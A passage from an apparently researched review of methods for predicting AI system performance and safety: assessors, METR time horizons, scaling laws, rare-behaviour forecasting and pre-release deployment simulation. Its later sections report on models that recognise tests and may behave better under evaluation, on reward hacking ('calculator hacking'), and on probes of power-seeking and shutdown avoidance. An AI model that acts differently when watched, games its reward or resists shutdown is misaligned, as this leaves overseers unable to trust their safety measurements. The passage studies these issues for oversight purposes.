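The regressions are the best methods in the first column and among the worst in the other two. They learn how answers to the sampled questions relate to the full score, but weak models provide no examples of high scores. Quadrupling the sample barely helps, presumably because the relationship learned from weak models is wrong for strong ones at any sample size.

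AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) avoids this by using the older models only to correct for luck in which questions were sampled. Suppose a new model gets 70% of the 50 sampled questions right, and forecasts based on the older models suggest that those questions were four points easier than the rest of a very large benchmark. AIPW then estimates about 66%. If the older models don't predict the new model's results well, the correction helps little, but the estimate still approaches the true score as the sample grows.

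The simplest alternative is to ask more questions. For stronger models, a plain average of 100 results beats every method that uses 50. For similar models, the best regression has an average error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while the plain average has an error of 3.3 with 100. Zhang and colleagues' own averages therefore do not support their claim that no method beats a plain average with twice as many questions, even for similar models.

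The regressions' failure is compatible with the generic assessor's success on GPT-4, which was also stronger than the models the assessor had learned from, because the two studies used different measures. AUROC measures only how well an assessor ranks questions, so an assessor that underestimated GPT-4's chance of success by 20 percentage points on every question would score the same as one that got the level right. Both results make sense if models largely agree on which questions are hard, but a stronger model's overall success rate has to be measured afresh. In that case, a company that upgrades its model can probably keep its assessor's ranking of familiar cases, but it would need new results to reset the threshold for accepting them.

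Researchers have since looked for ways to tell which predicted scores to trust. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examines 133 benchmarks for signs that a score will be hard to predict, such as a lack of closely related benchmarks. It combines these signs with the amount of disagreement between several predictors to estimate how reliable each forecast is. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method for comparing models that have not answered the same questions, as is often the case in old records. Both papers predict average scores rather than single answers.

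### A new benchmark

ADeLe's and PredictaBoard's assessors both did worse on unfamiliar benchmarks than on familiar ones. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a public contest from Stanford AIMS, focuses on this problem. Each team submits a program that estimates the probability that a given AI system will answer a given question correctly. The organisers randomly divided the benchmarks into a public pool for training and a hidden pool for testing. The program receives the text of the question and facts about the system, such as its developer, release date and *harness*, the software that runs the model as an agent. The same model in two harnesses counts as two systems.

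The organisers also want to know how much evidence a good forecast takes. For each pair of a system and a hidden benchmark, they set half of the questions aside as a source of examples and score the program on the other half. The program makes its forecasts after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the example results. It can choose which results to see, but the candidates arrive one at a time, and it can't go back to one it has skipped. If $B_n$ is the Brier score after $n$ results, the final score is

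$$0.1B_0 + 0.2B_1 + 0.2B_3 + 0.2B_7 + 0.2B_{15} + 0.1B_{31}$$

The final score is the average height of a curve drawn through the six scores, with the numbers of results spaced on a logarithmic scale. The first and last scores get half the weight of the others because each touches only one segment of the curve. In the organisers' invented example, the Brier score falls from 0.22 with no results to 0.09 with 31 results, and the final score is 0.14. Always forecasting 50% would give a score of 0.25.

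Forecasts made without any results from the hidden benchmark count for only a tenth of the score. A program could therefore do fairly well by estimating each system's success rate on each benchmark and ignoring the questions. If these success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the best estimate of the rate after $k$ successes in $n$ results is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, and always forecasting this number would give a final score of about 0.20. Even a program that knew every success rate exactly could not get below 0.167 without using the questions, so under this assumption only a lower score would prove that a program can tell one question from another. Real success rates will not be spread so evenly, but the organisers could calculate the same limit from their data and publish it beside the results.

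The final ranking of programs should at least be fair, because every team gets the same test cases. The organisers' page lists the predictability of AI responses as a contest subject but does not mention the predictable AI agenda. In October 2026 the page contained rules and invented examples but no results.

It is harder to forecast a score before anyone has built the benchmark. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each score, they had a language model write a description of the test from the original papers, leaving out the dataset's name and any results. They then asked other models to forecast the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

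| Forecaster | Average error, scores from 2023–2024 | Average error, scores from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average score | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Regression on a numerical representation of the description | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's error of 15 points is about a third smaller than the error from always guessing the average score, but it is still too large for most decisions about using a model. In a pilot study, seven doctoral students in the field made 20 forecasts each. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average score. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same cases.

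Because GPT-5 might have seen some of the published results during training, the researchers also asked it to forecast 79 scores from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. The average error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its success. GPT-5 also forecast its own error in this study, before the paper was searchable, at 16.0 points.

GPT-5 was better at comparing parts of the same benchmark, and could often predict which of two parts would be harder for the model. This would help a researcher who has several ideas for a test but can build only one. It may help less with a final benchmark design, because some of GPT-5's largest prediction errors were on tasks with several dependent steps, where it underestimated how mistakes add up.

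The forecaster also had an important advantage in this study, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are older than GPT-5 and researchers had published a great deal about their strengths and weaknesses. The descriptions also came from finished papers, which contain details that an early proposal would lack. Forecasting how a new model will do on a new benchmark is probably harder than these figures suggest.

### Agents and the length of a task

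Agents can work for hours on one task, and the wording of such a task is less informative than the wording of an exam question. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes each task mainly by how long it takes a human expert. For example, speeding up a trading program by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip takes a person about eight hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals where it can and otherwise uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

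METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to an agent's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$. The constant $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls, and $h$ is the length of task at which the agent has an even chance of success. METR calls $h$ the agent's 50% *time horizon*. It is a measure of difficulty, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The podcast episode AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, as four hours and 50 minutes.

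METR's curve is an assessor with a single input, like the curve that predicts car A's success from the bends in the road. But the horizon is only one point on the curve, so anyone using it to decide which work to delegate also needs to know the slope, $\beta$. Suppose two agents both have a horizon of four hours and 50 minutes, but $\beta$ is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. On a half-hour task, the first agent has a 91% chance of success and the second 76%. A company that needs 80% reliability can give the first agent tasks of up to about 72 minutes, but the second only tasks of up to about 18 minutes.

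To use the curve on a new task, forecasters also have to estimate how long a person would take. METR usually has measured times, but a programmer with an unexplained bug may not know whether fixing it will take ten minutes or two days. The curve also gives the same forecast for every eight-hour task, although an agent may be much better at some than at others. METR's tasks are largely about software, so the curve may not apply to other work, such as legal work.

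An agent's own confidence could help distinguish the tasks it succeeds at from tasks of the same length that it fails. However, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that newer agents have become better at recognising their successes only on some kinds of task.

Unlike other assessors, the curve can be extended to agents that do not exist yet. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take about three hours. In METR's original study, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and growth may have sped up since, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re.

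If $\beta$ is 1, an agent with a horizon of four hours and 50 minutes has a 38% chance of completing an eight-hour task. After 14 months of growth at the original rate, the horizon would be four times as long, and the forecast for a new agent on the same task would be 71%. Forecasts for future systems rarely apply to a particular kind of task, as this one does. It assumes the trend continues, the slope stays the same and the task resembles METR's.

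Trends in AI capability can change. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI capability around the time that developers introduced reasoning models. The fourth measure comes from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Progress on that measure continued along its earlier trend, perhaps because recent training had not focused on that kind of work. A forecast that extended the earlier trends would have underestimated progress on three measures and been about right on the fourth.

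### Scaling laws and the break of 2026

Scaling laws are the best-known tool for predicting models before anyone trains them. Developers train a series of smaller models, measure how each one's error falls as they use more computing power, and extend the curve. One common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $L$ is the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computing power cannot lower, and researchers fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to the smaller models' results. If $b$ is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains. Each further reduction is therefore smaller and needs far more computing power.

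*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss on a text is the average over all its words or word fragments (*tokens*), also called *log-perplexity*. This average measures *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, before developers train it further to reason, follow instructions and use tools.

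In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki (2026) proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use this measure to compare progress and agree on safety limits. The last column below converts the loss into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token.

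| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since steady growth in computing power brings smaller and smaller reductions in loss. Extending the old line from February to November 2026 gives a fall of less than 0.02, while the new line falls by about 0.12.

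The laws may still be right. A scaling law describes what happens when developers use more computing power with much the same methods, and both the methods and the amount of computing power can change suddenly. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research all at once. If so, much of the steep fall was a one-off catch-up, and the new line would be a poor guide to 2027. If AI systems are now speeding up research, the fall could continue or become steeper. We cannot tell from the loss data alone which explanation is right.

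Part of the pattern may also come from how it was measured. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blogger doubts this but does not rule it out, because the test sample was small.

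Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, but one divides it into 25% more tokens. That model spreads the same total loss over more tokens, so its loss per token is 0.72 if the other model's is 0.90. Measuring loss per character instead would remove this particular difference.

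### From the loss to a single answer

Even a perfect forecast of a future model's loss would be little help in predicting whether the model can fix a particular bug. The first reason is that pretraining is only part of how developers build a model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI. He says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Don't Worry About the Vase likewise notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although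 OpenAI's models improved greatly.

It is also unclear which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Pachocki expects important new capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be". Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A developer might therefore forecast the loss of its next model to two decimal places and still be surprised by what the model can do.

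Researchers can also forecast benchmark scores directly, without first predicting the loss. *Observational scaling laws*, which Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss in *100 instances is all you need*, estimate a few underlying abilities from many models' results on simple benchmarks and use these to predict scores on complex tasks. But the prediction is still an average, so it doesn't show which questions a model will get right. Suppose a company's current model answers 60% of its questions correctly, and a reliable forecast puts the next model at 70%. The new model might get all the old successes right, along with a quarter of the old failures. It might instead get all the old failures right and lose half of the old successes. The forecast fits both cases, but in the second, a user who had learned when to trust the old model would be badly misled.

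The second pattern is unlikely in practice, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models. A forecaster can therefore predict more than the average, for example by combining a predicted success rate with a ranking of the questions by how hard they were for older models. This should work best on familiar questions. It offers little help with an ability that no older model had, because older models failed every task that required it, so those tasks can't be ranked by difficulty.

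## Can unsafe behaviour be predicted in the same way?

Zhou and colleagues list safety beside correctness as something to predict, but their evidence is about performance. In all seven scenarios that the journal paper works through with data, the target is success at a task or, for scaling laws, a language model's test loss. The same formulas apply to safety if validity $V$ is 1 for a harmless result and 0 for a harmful one. The practical difficulties are that serious harm is rare, so an assessor has few examples to learn from, and that a system may behave differently when someone is testing it.

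The Brier score is not very useful when harm is rare, because a forecaster who calls every answer safe scores almost perfectly. The acceptable error rate is also much lower for harm than for exam questions, and even on exam questions PredictaBoard's assessors had almost no valid region left when the required accuracy rose above 95%.

### Moderation filters as predictors

Companies already use moderation filters, which are one kind of harm prediction. Zhou and colleagues group these filters with assessors because both are separate models that map the features of an input to an outcome.

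Predicting whether a model's answer will break the safety rules is different from judging whether a prompt looks dangerous. A model may refuse an alarming request, which makes the output safe, or give an offensive answer to an innocent question. A filter that looks only for forbidden topics in prompts therefore does not predict the model's behaviour. To do that, it needs information about the model, such as the safety scores of its past answers to similar prompts, and developers have to update that information whenever they change the model.

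Because a model's answers vary, even a perfect request filter can predict only the probability of harm. Suppose a prompt leads to an unsafe answer 2% of the time. Blocking it loses 49 harmless answers for every unsafe one prevented. A filter applied to the answer can block just the unsafe one, because the text is already written and the only remaining uncertainty is how to judge it. Like other reactive predictors, though, this filter may come too late to stop an agent's action, and Zhou and colleagues add that privacy concerns can rule it out.

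Both kinds of filter raise many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 would lead to a harmful answer, and a filter catches 95% of those requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Among a million requests, it stops 95 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of what it blocks is harmless. Its AUROC is 0.97, well above the 0.839 that ADeLe's assessors averaged on familiar tasks. A company that uses a filter needs these counts, which the AUROC does not give.

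### Harm that no test has shown

Suppose a company runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the test rules out only failure rates above 0.3%, and a system with that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. To rule out more than one failure per million uses, the company would need about three million trials without a failure. An assessor trained on the 1,000 results would do no better, because it would have no example of a failure.

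Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a test of the same size. They estimate the probability that a model would misbehave on each query, the query's *elicitation probability*, instead of just recording whether it did. One way is to sample many answers to the same query and count the bad ones. Another, which takes less computation, is to use the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad answer. A query that produced only harmless answers in testing may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one.

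Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers study how these grow as the number of queries increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events.

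For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. The company would therefore expect bad answers in a large deployment, even though its test of 1,000 queries probably produced none.

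The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using four of Anthropic's models. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with results for a much larger set. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of focusing on the most dangerous ones.

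| What the researchers forecast | Their method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | about 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Some very large misses probably account for much of that average, since 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, that share rose to 86%. The method also underestimated the worst query's probability only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so it was less likely to make a deployment look safer than it was.

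The last row of the table matters because small risks add up over many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

In a second experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 in cases where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers caution that answers to multiple-choice questions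 may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

The method assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same mix. This assumption fails when users adapt their requests to the model or find new applications for it. The largest deployments in the experiments had 500,000 queries, whereas popular models receive billions. The forecast also covers the deployment as a whole, so a company can learn from it that some request in the next 100,000 will probably cause harm, but can't use it to identify that request and filter it out.

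### Tendencies that can fail in two directions

Some failures come from how a system tends to behave, even though it could do better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* calls these tendencies *propensities* and tests whether they help assessors. In one example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both miss the best option.

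A standard ability curve cannot represent this, because it only ever rises. If $\theta$ is a model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of a question and $a$ the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in ADeLe's formula.

For a propensity, the researchers multiply a rising curve by a falling one. Each question has an *ideal band* from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and

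$$P = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}$$

where $r$ is half the width of the band. The denominator makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The steepness $a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$ is greater for narrow bands, which keeps the chance near 50% at both edges.

In the paper's plot of the gambling question, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. With $a=1$, a model at −1 always chooses well, a model at 1 does so 54% of the time, and a model at 2 only 17% of the time. If a model can never have too much of a quality, the band has no upper limit and the formula becomes the ability curve again. A tendency to deceive would need a band with no lower limit.

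The researchers wrote roughly 250 easy questions for each of four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, caution about risk, sociability, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 estimated each question's ideal band. The researchers then told twelve models to lean one way or the other, to various degrees, and worked out each model's propensity from its answers. The measured propensity usually followed the instruction closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more, but GPT-4o's sociability followed it only loosely (0.60).

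To test how much this adds to prediction, the researchers used 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the accompanying text. A model should answer only the questions that the text answers and decline the others, so both overconfidence and timidity cause errors. The researchers trained assessors on ADeLe's 18 demand levels, with and without ratings of the tendencies that each question elicits. The table shows the average AUROC.

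| Instruction to the model | Demand levels only | Plus ultracrepidarianism | Plus all four tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Answer boldly | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The gain is at most 0.02, on questions chosen because this tendency should matter. On six ordinary benchmarks, the ratings added almost nothing (0.0015) when the assessor had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. They added 0.019 when it was tested on a benchmark it had not seen, and ten of the twelve models improved. The second result is more encouraging because assessors are weakest on unfamiliar benchmarks.

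All these assessors predict whether an answer is correct. The two-sided curve would suit some safety problems well, such as models refusing too much or too little, but someone would have to label harmful outcomes and test the curve on them. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more for agents on long tasks and in social settings, but leave those cases for future work.

One study covers social settings, though it too predicts scores. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed entries to the Melting Pot contest, in which AI agents had to get along with unfamiliar agents in 51 simulated scenarios. Each scenario is labelled with the qualities it calls for, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. The researchers used an entry's scores to estimate the probability that it had each quality, then used these estimates to predict other scores. Their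 model multiplies the chances of meeting each demand, so, unlike in ADeLe's formula, strength in one quality cannot make up for the lack of another.

For most entries, the predictions were more accurate than guessing the entry's average score, but they were weak for several. The test was also easy because the researchers split the data by blocks of five episodes, not by scenario, so the test scenarios also appeared in the training data. The study therefore does not show that anyone can predict how an agent will treat others in a new scenario.

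Its account of the contest is more relevant to safety. The high-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that did not require cooperation, while some low-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner had hand-written rules for particular environments, and Tešić and colleagues suspect that several leading entries had specialised in situations where cooperation brought no advantage. The contest score would therefore have been a poor way to predict which agents would cooperate well.

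### Systems that recognise a test

An assessor learns from records, and for harmful behaviour these mostly come from tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the assessor will underestimate the risk in real use. Suppose a model does harm in 0.1% of test cases and 0.9% of similar cases in use. An assessor that is perfectly calibrated on the tests would understate the risk in use by a factor of nine, and more tests of the same kind would make its estimate more precise without correcting it. The calculation for 1,000 clean trials fails for the same reason. The assessor can also overestimate the risk. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has detected that its actions have no consequences.

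Models can tell tests from real use to some extent. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could sort transcripts into tests and real conversations better than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes of six models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The models therefore represent some difference between the prompts, but this result doesn't show that they act on it.

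The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. It also cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But a small gap can matter when harm is rare, as in the example above, where the gap is only 0.8 percentage points.

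Checking whether a model mentions being tested cannot establish whether it is aware of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model raised the possibility about as often in most safety tests as in ordinary use, but adds that a model's silence is no evidence that it is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

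The agenda's journal paper describes checking whether predictability holds when people deploy a system at larger scale as a major challenge for the coming years, but it does not discuss systems that recognise when they are being tested. In the agenda's terms, a test that the model can recognise belongs to a different ecosystem from the one in which people use the model. The obvious remedy is to collect records that more closely resemble real use.

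In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. The share of bad replies was their forecast, which they checked after release by running the same grader on real traffic. By their estimates, the new model classified the conversation as a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, and far less often than in traditional safety tests.

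When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the categories that allow a comparison, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. However, for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, though it was better in eight of the eleven categories where the rate changed substantially.

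The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers reward it. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including the tools the model can use. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly. The figures also depend on the grader. If the grader overlooks a kind of misbehaviour, it does so both before and after release, so the forecast still looks accurate.

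The simulation forecasts rates of unsafe behaviour, so it does not warn a user about a particular request. Its graded replies could in principle be used to train an assessor to give such warnings. But at 1.7 cases per 100,000, even the 1.3 million conversations in the whole study would contain only about 22 examples.

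## How far has the agenda been taken up?

The agenda's methods seem to have spread further than its name, partly because other researchers arrived at similar ones through educational testing and mathematics. Using the methods doesn't show that people accept the agenda's priorities, since a company can forecast its model's failures without agreeing that predictability matters more than performance.

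### The name and the people behind it

Hernández-Orallo was promoting the idea before the initiative began. His website lists the talk "Don't Trust Your AI System: Model Its Validity Instead", which he gave for a United Nations series on 14 November 2022, five weeks before he announced "Predictable AI". He later spoke about predictable AI and related subjects at a UNESCO conference and an Alan Turing Institute workshop, among other places. Imperial I-X, the AI initiative of Imperial College London, hosted him on 30 January 2024. This list shows how active he has been, but not how many others have adopted the name.

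The agenda paper also comes largely from two cities, with thirteen of its fifteen authors giving an address in Valencia or Cambridge. Of the six speakers CSER named for the founding event in March 2023, only the two already at Cambridge, Lucy Cheke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became co-authors.

Citation counts are not yet a good measure of the agenda's influence. The journal article came out on 30 January 2026 and has had less than a year to be cited. The preprint has been online since October 2023, and Zhou and colleagues revised it in October 2024 and January 2025. A fair count would combine citations of the preprint and the article, exclude those by the authors and their regular collaborators, and separate papers that use the agenda's definitions from those that only mention it as related work.

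Several of the agenda paper's authors now also work under the broader name "AI evaluation", so a search for only "predictable AI" would miss this work. Six of the eight contributors to the February 2026 issue of the monthly newsletter *AI Evaluation Digest* co-wrote the agenda paper. Hernández-Orallo, one of the newsletter's founders, also runs the International Programme on AI Evaluation. The programme's first open lectures were by Tom Dietterich, on uncertainty estimation, and Joel Leibo, on multi-agent systems. Leibo had spoken at the agenda's founding event.

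### Who has paid for the work

In the journal article, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge two grants with "Predictable AI" in their titles. A 2024 Spanish grant supports the project "Towards Predictable AI" (PREDAIT). OpenAI supports Hernández-Orallo's research through a grant to a Cambridge programme, "AI Progress through the Lens of Predictable AI Ecosystems". Zhou and colleagues also thank "Open Philanthropy Long-term Future Fund", without naming a project, and several regional and national funders in Spain.

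Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended $517,693 over two years for a different project by some of the same people. Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and Cheke lead the project, a benchmark to test how well AI agents do data science. Good Ventures' *Cambridge in America* page lists the award date as July 2024. The benchmark's results could be used to train assessors, but its stated purpose is to evaluate performance.

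In the article's statement of competing interests, Hernández-Orallo reports financial support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The institute lists a $220,000 grant to him for *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project that studies safety using measures of how general an AI system is, to complement measures of performance. He doesn't specify in the statement what the support was for, so it may not be this grant.

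These grants show that funders thought the researchers or their subject worth supporting, but the funders may not use the methods themselves. OpenAI, for example, could fund research on predictable AI without attaching an assessor to any of its own models.

### Microsoft's part in ADeLe

Microsoft researchers helped to develop ADeLe, a method that rates questions on 18 scales, and the company's grant programme for research on large AI models supported the study. Hernández-Orallo visited Microsoft Research Asia in July 2024 for a project under that programme and has since started another project there, called AgentGuard.

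Microsoft and Cambridge describe their collaboration differently. Microsoft's *ADeLe* announcement credits the method to Microsoft researchers working with Princeton and the Universitat Politècnica de València. Cambridge Judge Business School (2026), in *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, describes a Cambridge-led study with many partners, including Microsoft and the Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that develops exams. Both announcements emphasise that ADeLe can predict success on new tasks, but neither links it to a wider agenda for predictable AI.

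Microsoft's announcement is also misleading about how good the predictions are. It claims about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B, even on unfamiliar tasks. This figure appears to be an AUROC, since the assessor's AUROCs for these two models were 0.882 and 0.870. AUROC measures ranking, so 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the forecasts are right. Those AUROCs are also for familiar tasks, and they fell to 0.852 and 0.843 on unfamiliar ones.

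### Similar methods from educational testing

Other researchers have arrived at similar methods through *psychometrics*, the science of measuring human abilities. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out that meteorologists and economists routinely make forecasts, whereas AI evaluators mostly describe past results. They imagine a table with a row for each AI system or student, a column for each question, and entries showing which answers were correct. The researchers want to predict the missing entries, which make up most of the table because no system takes every test.

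This is close to what an assessor does. There is also a historical link, since Truong and colleagues credit Hernández-Orallo's 2017 book with making the fullest case for applying the same measurement theory to people, animals and machines. But most of their methods come from human exams and are much older than the agenda.

One of these methods is *adaptive testing*, which exams such as the GRE, a test for admission to postgraduate study, have used for years. The test estimates a candidate's ability from the answers so far, chooses the most informative next question, and updates the estimate. In the simplest model, the information from a question is proportional to

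$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 for a question that the candidate has an even chance of answering, but only about 0.05 for one with a 95% chance of success. The harder question is therefore about five times as informative. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 questions, Truong and colleagues report that about 31 well-chosen questions were enough for a reliability of 95%.

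Here the predictions for single questions are used only to get an overall score with less testing. An adaptive test can estimate a system's ability precisely without predicting which of a user's future requests will fail. Truong and colleagues call the task of filling gaps in the table "largely solved", but much of their evidence concerns overall scores and rankings. In one study they cite, adaptive testing recovered a model's benchmark accuracy to within 2% using 1% to 18% of the questions, which doesn't show how well a single missing answer could be predicted.

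Two harder problems appear less settled. The first is predicting the difficulty of new questions. Researchers can do this for some reading questions from their wording, but have not tested it on open-ended or interactive tasks. The second, which is harder still, is predicting the answers of a student or model that nobody has observed. Simulated answers matched real ones well on a reading test, with a correlation of 0.93, but when language models imitated students on programming problems, the best correlation between estimated and real abilities was about 0.36.

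### DARPA's search for guarantees

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has a programme called AI Quantified (AIQ) that takes a mathematical approach to prediction. *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), by the software company Kitware, explains how the programme divides the work. Some teams develop theories that predict, with formal guarantees, the outputs of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Kitware tests these predictions on real data and full-sized models with an open-source toolkit called MAGNET.

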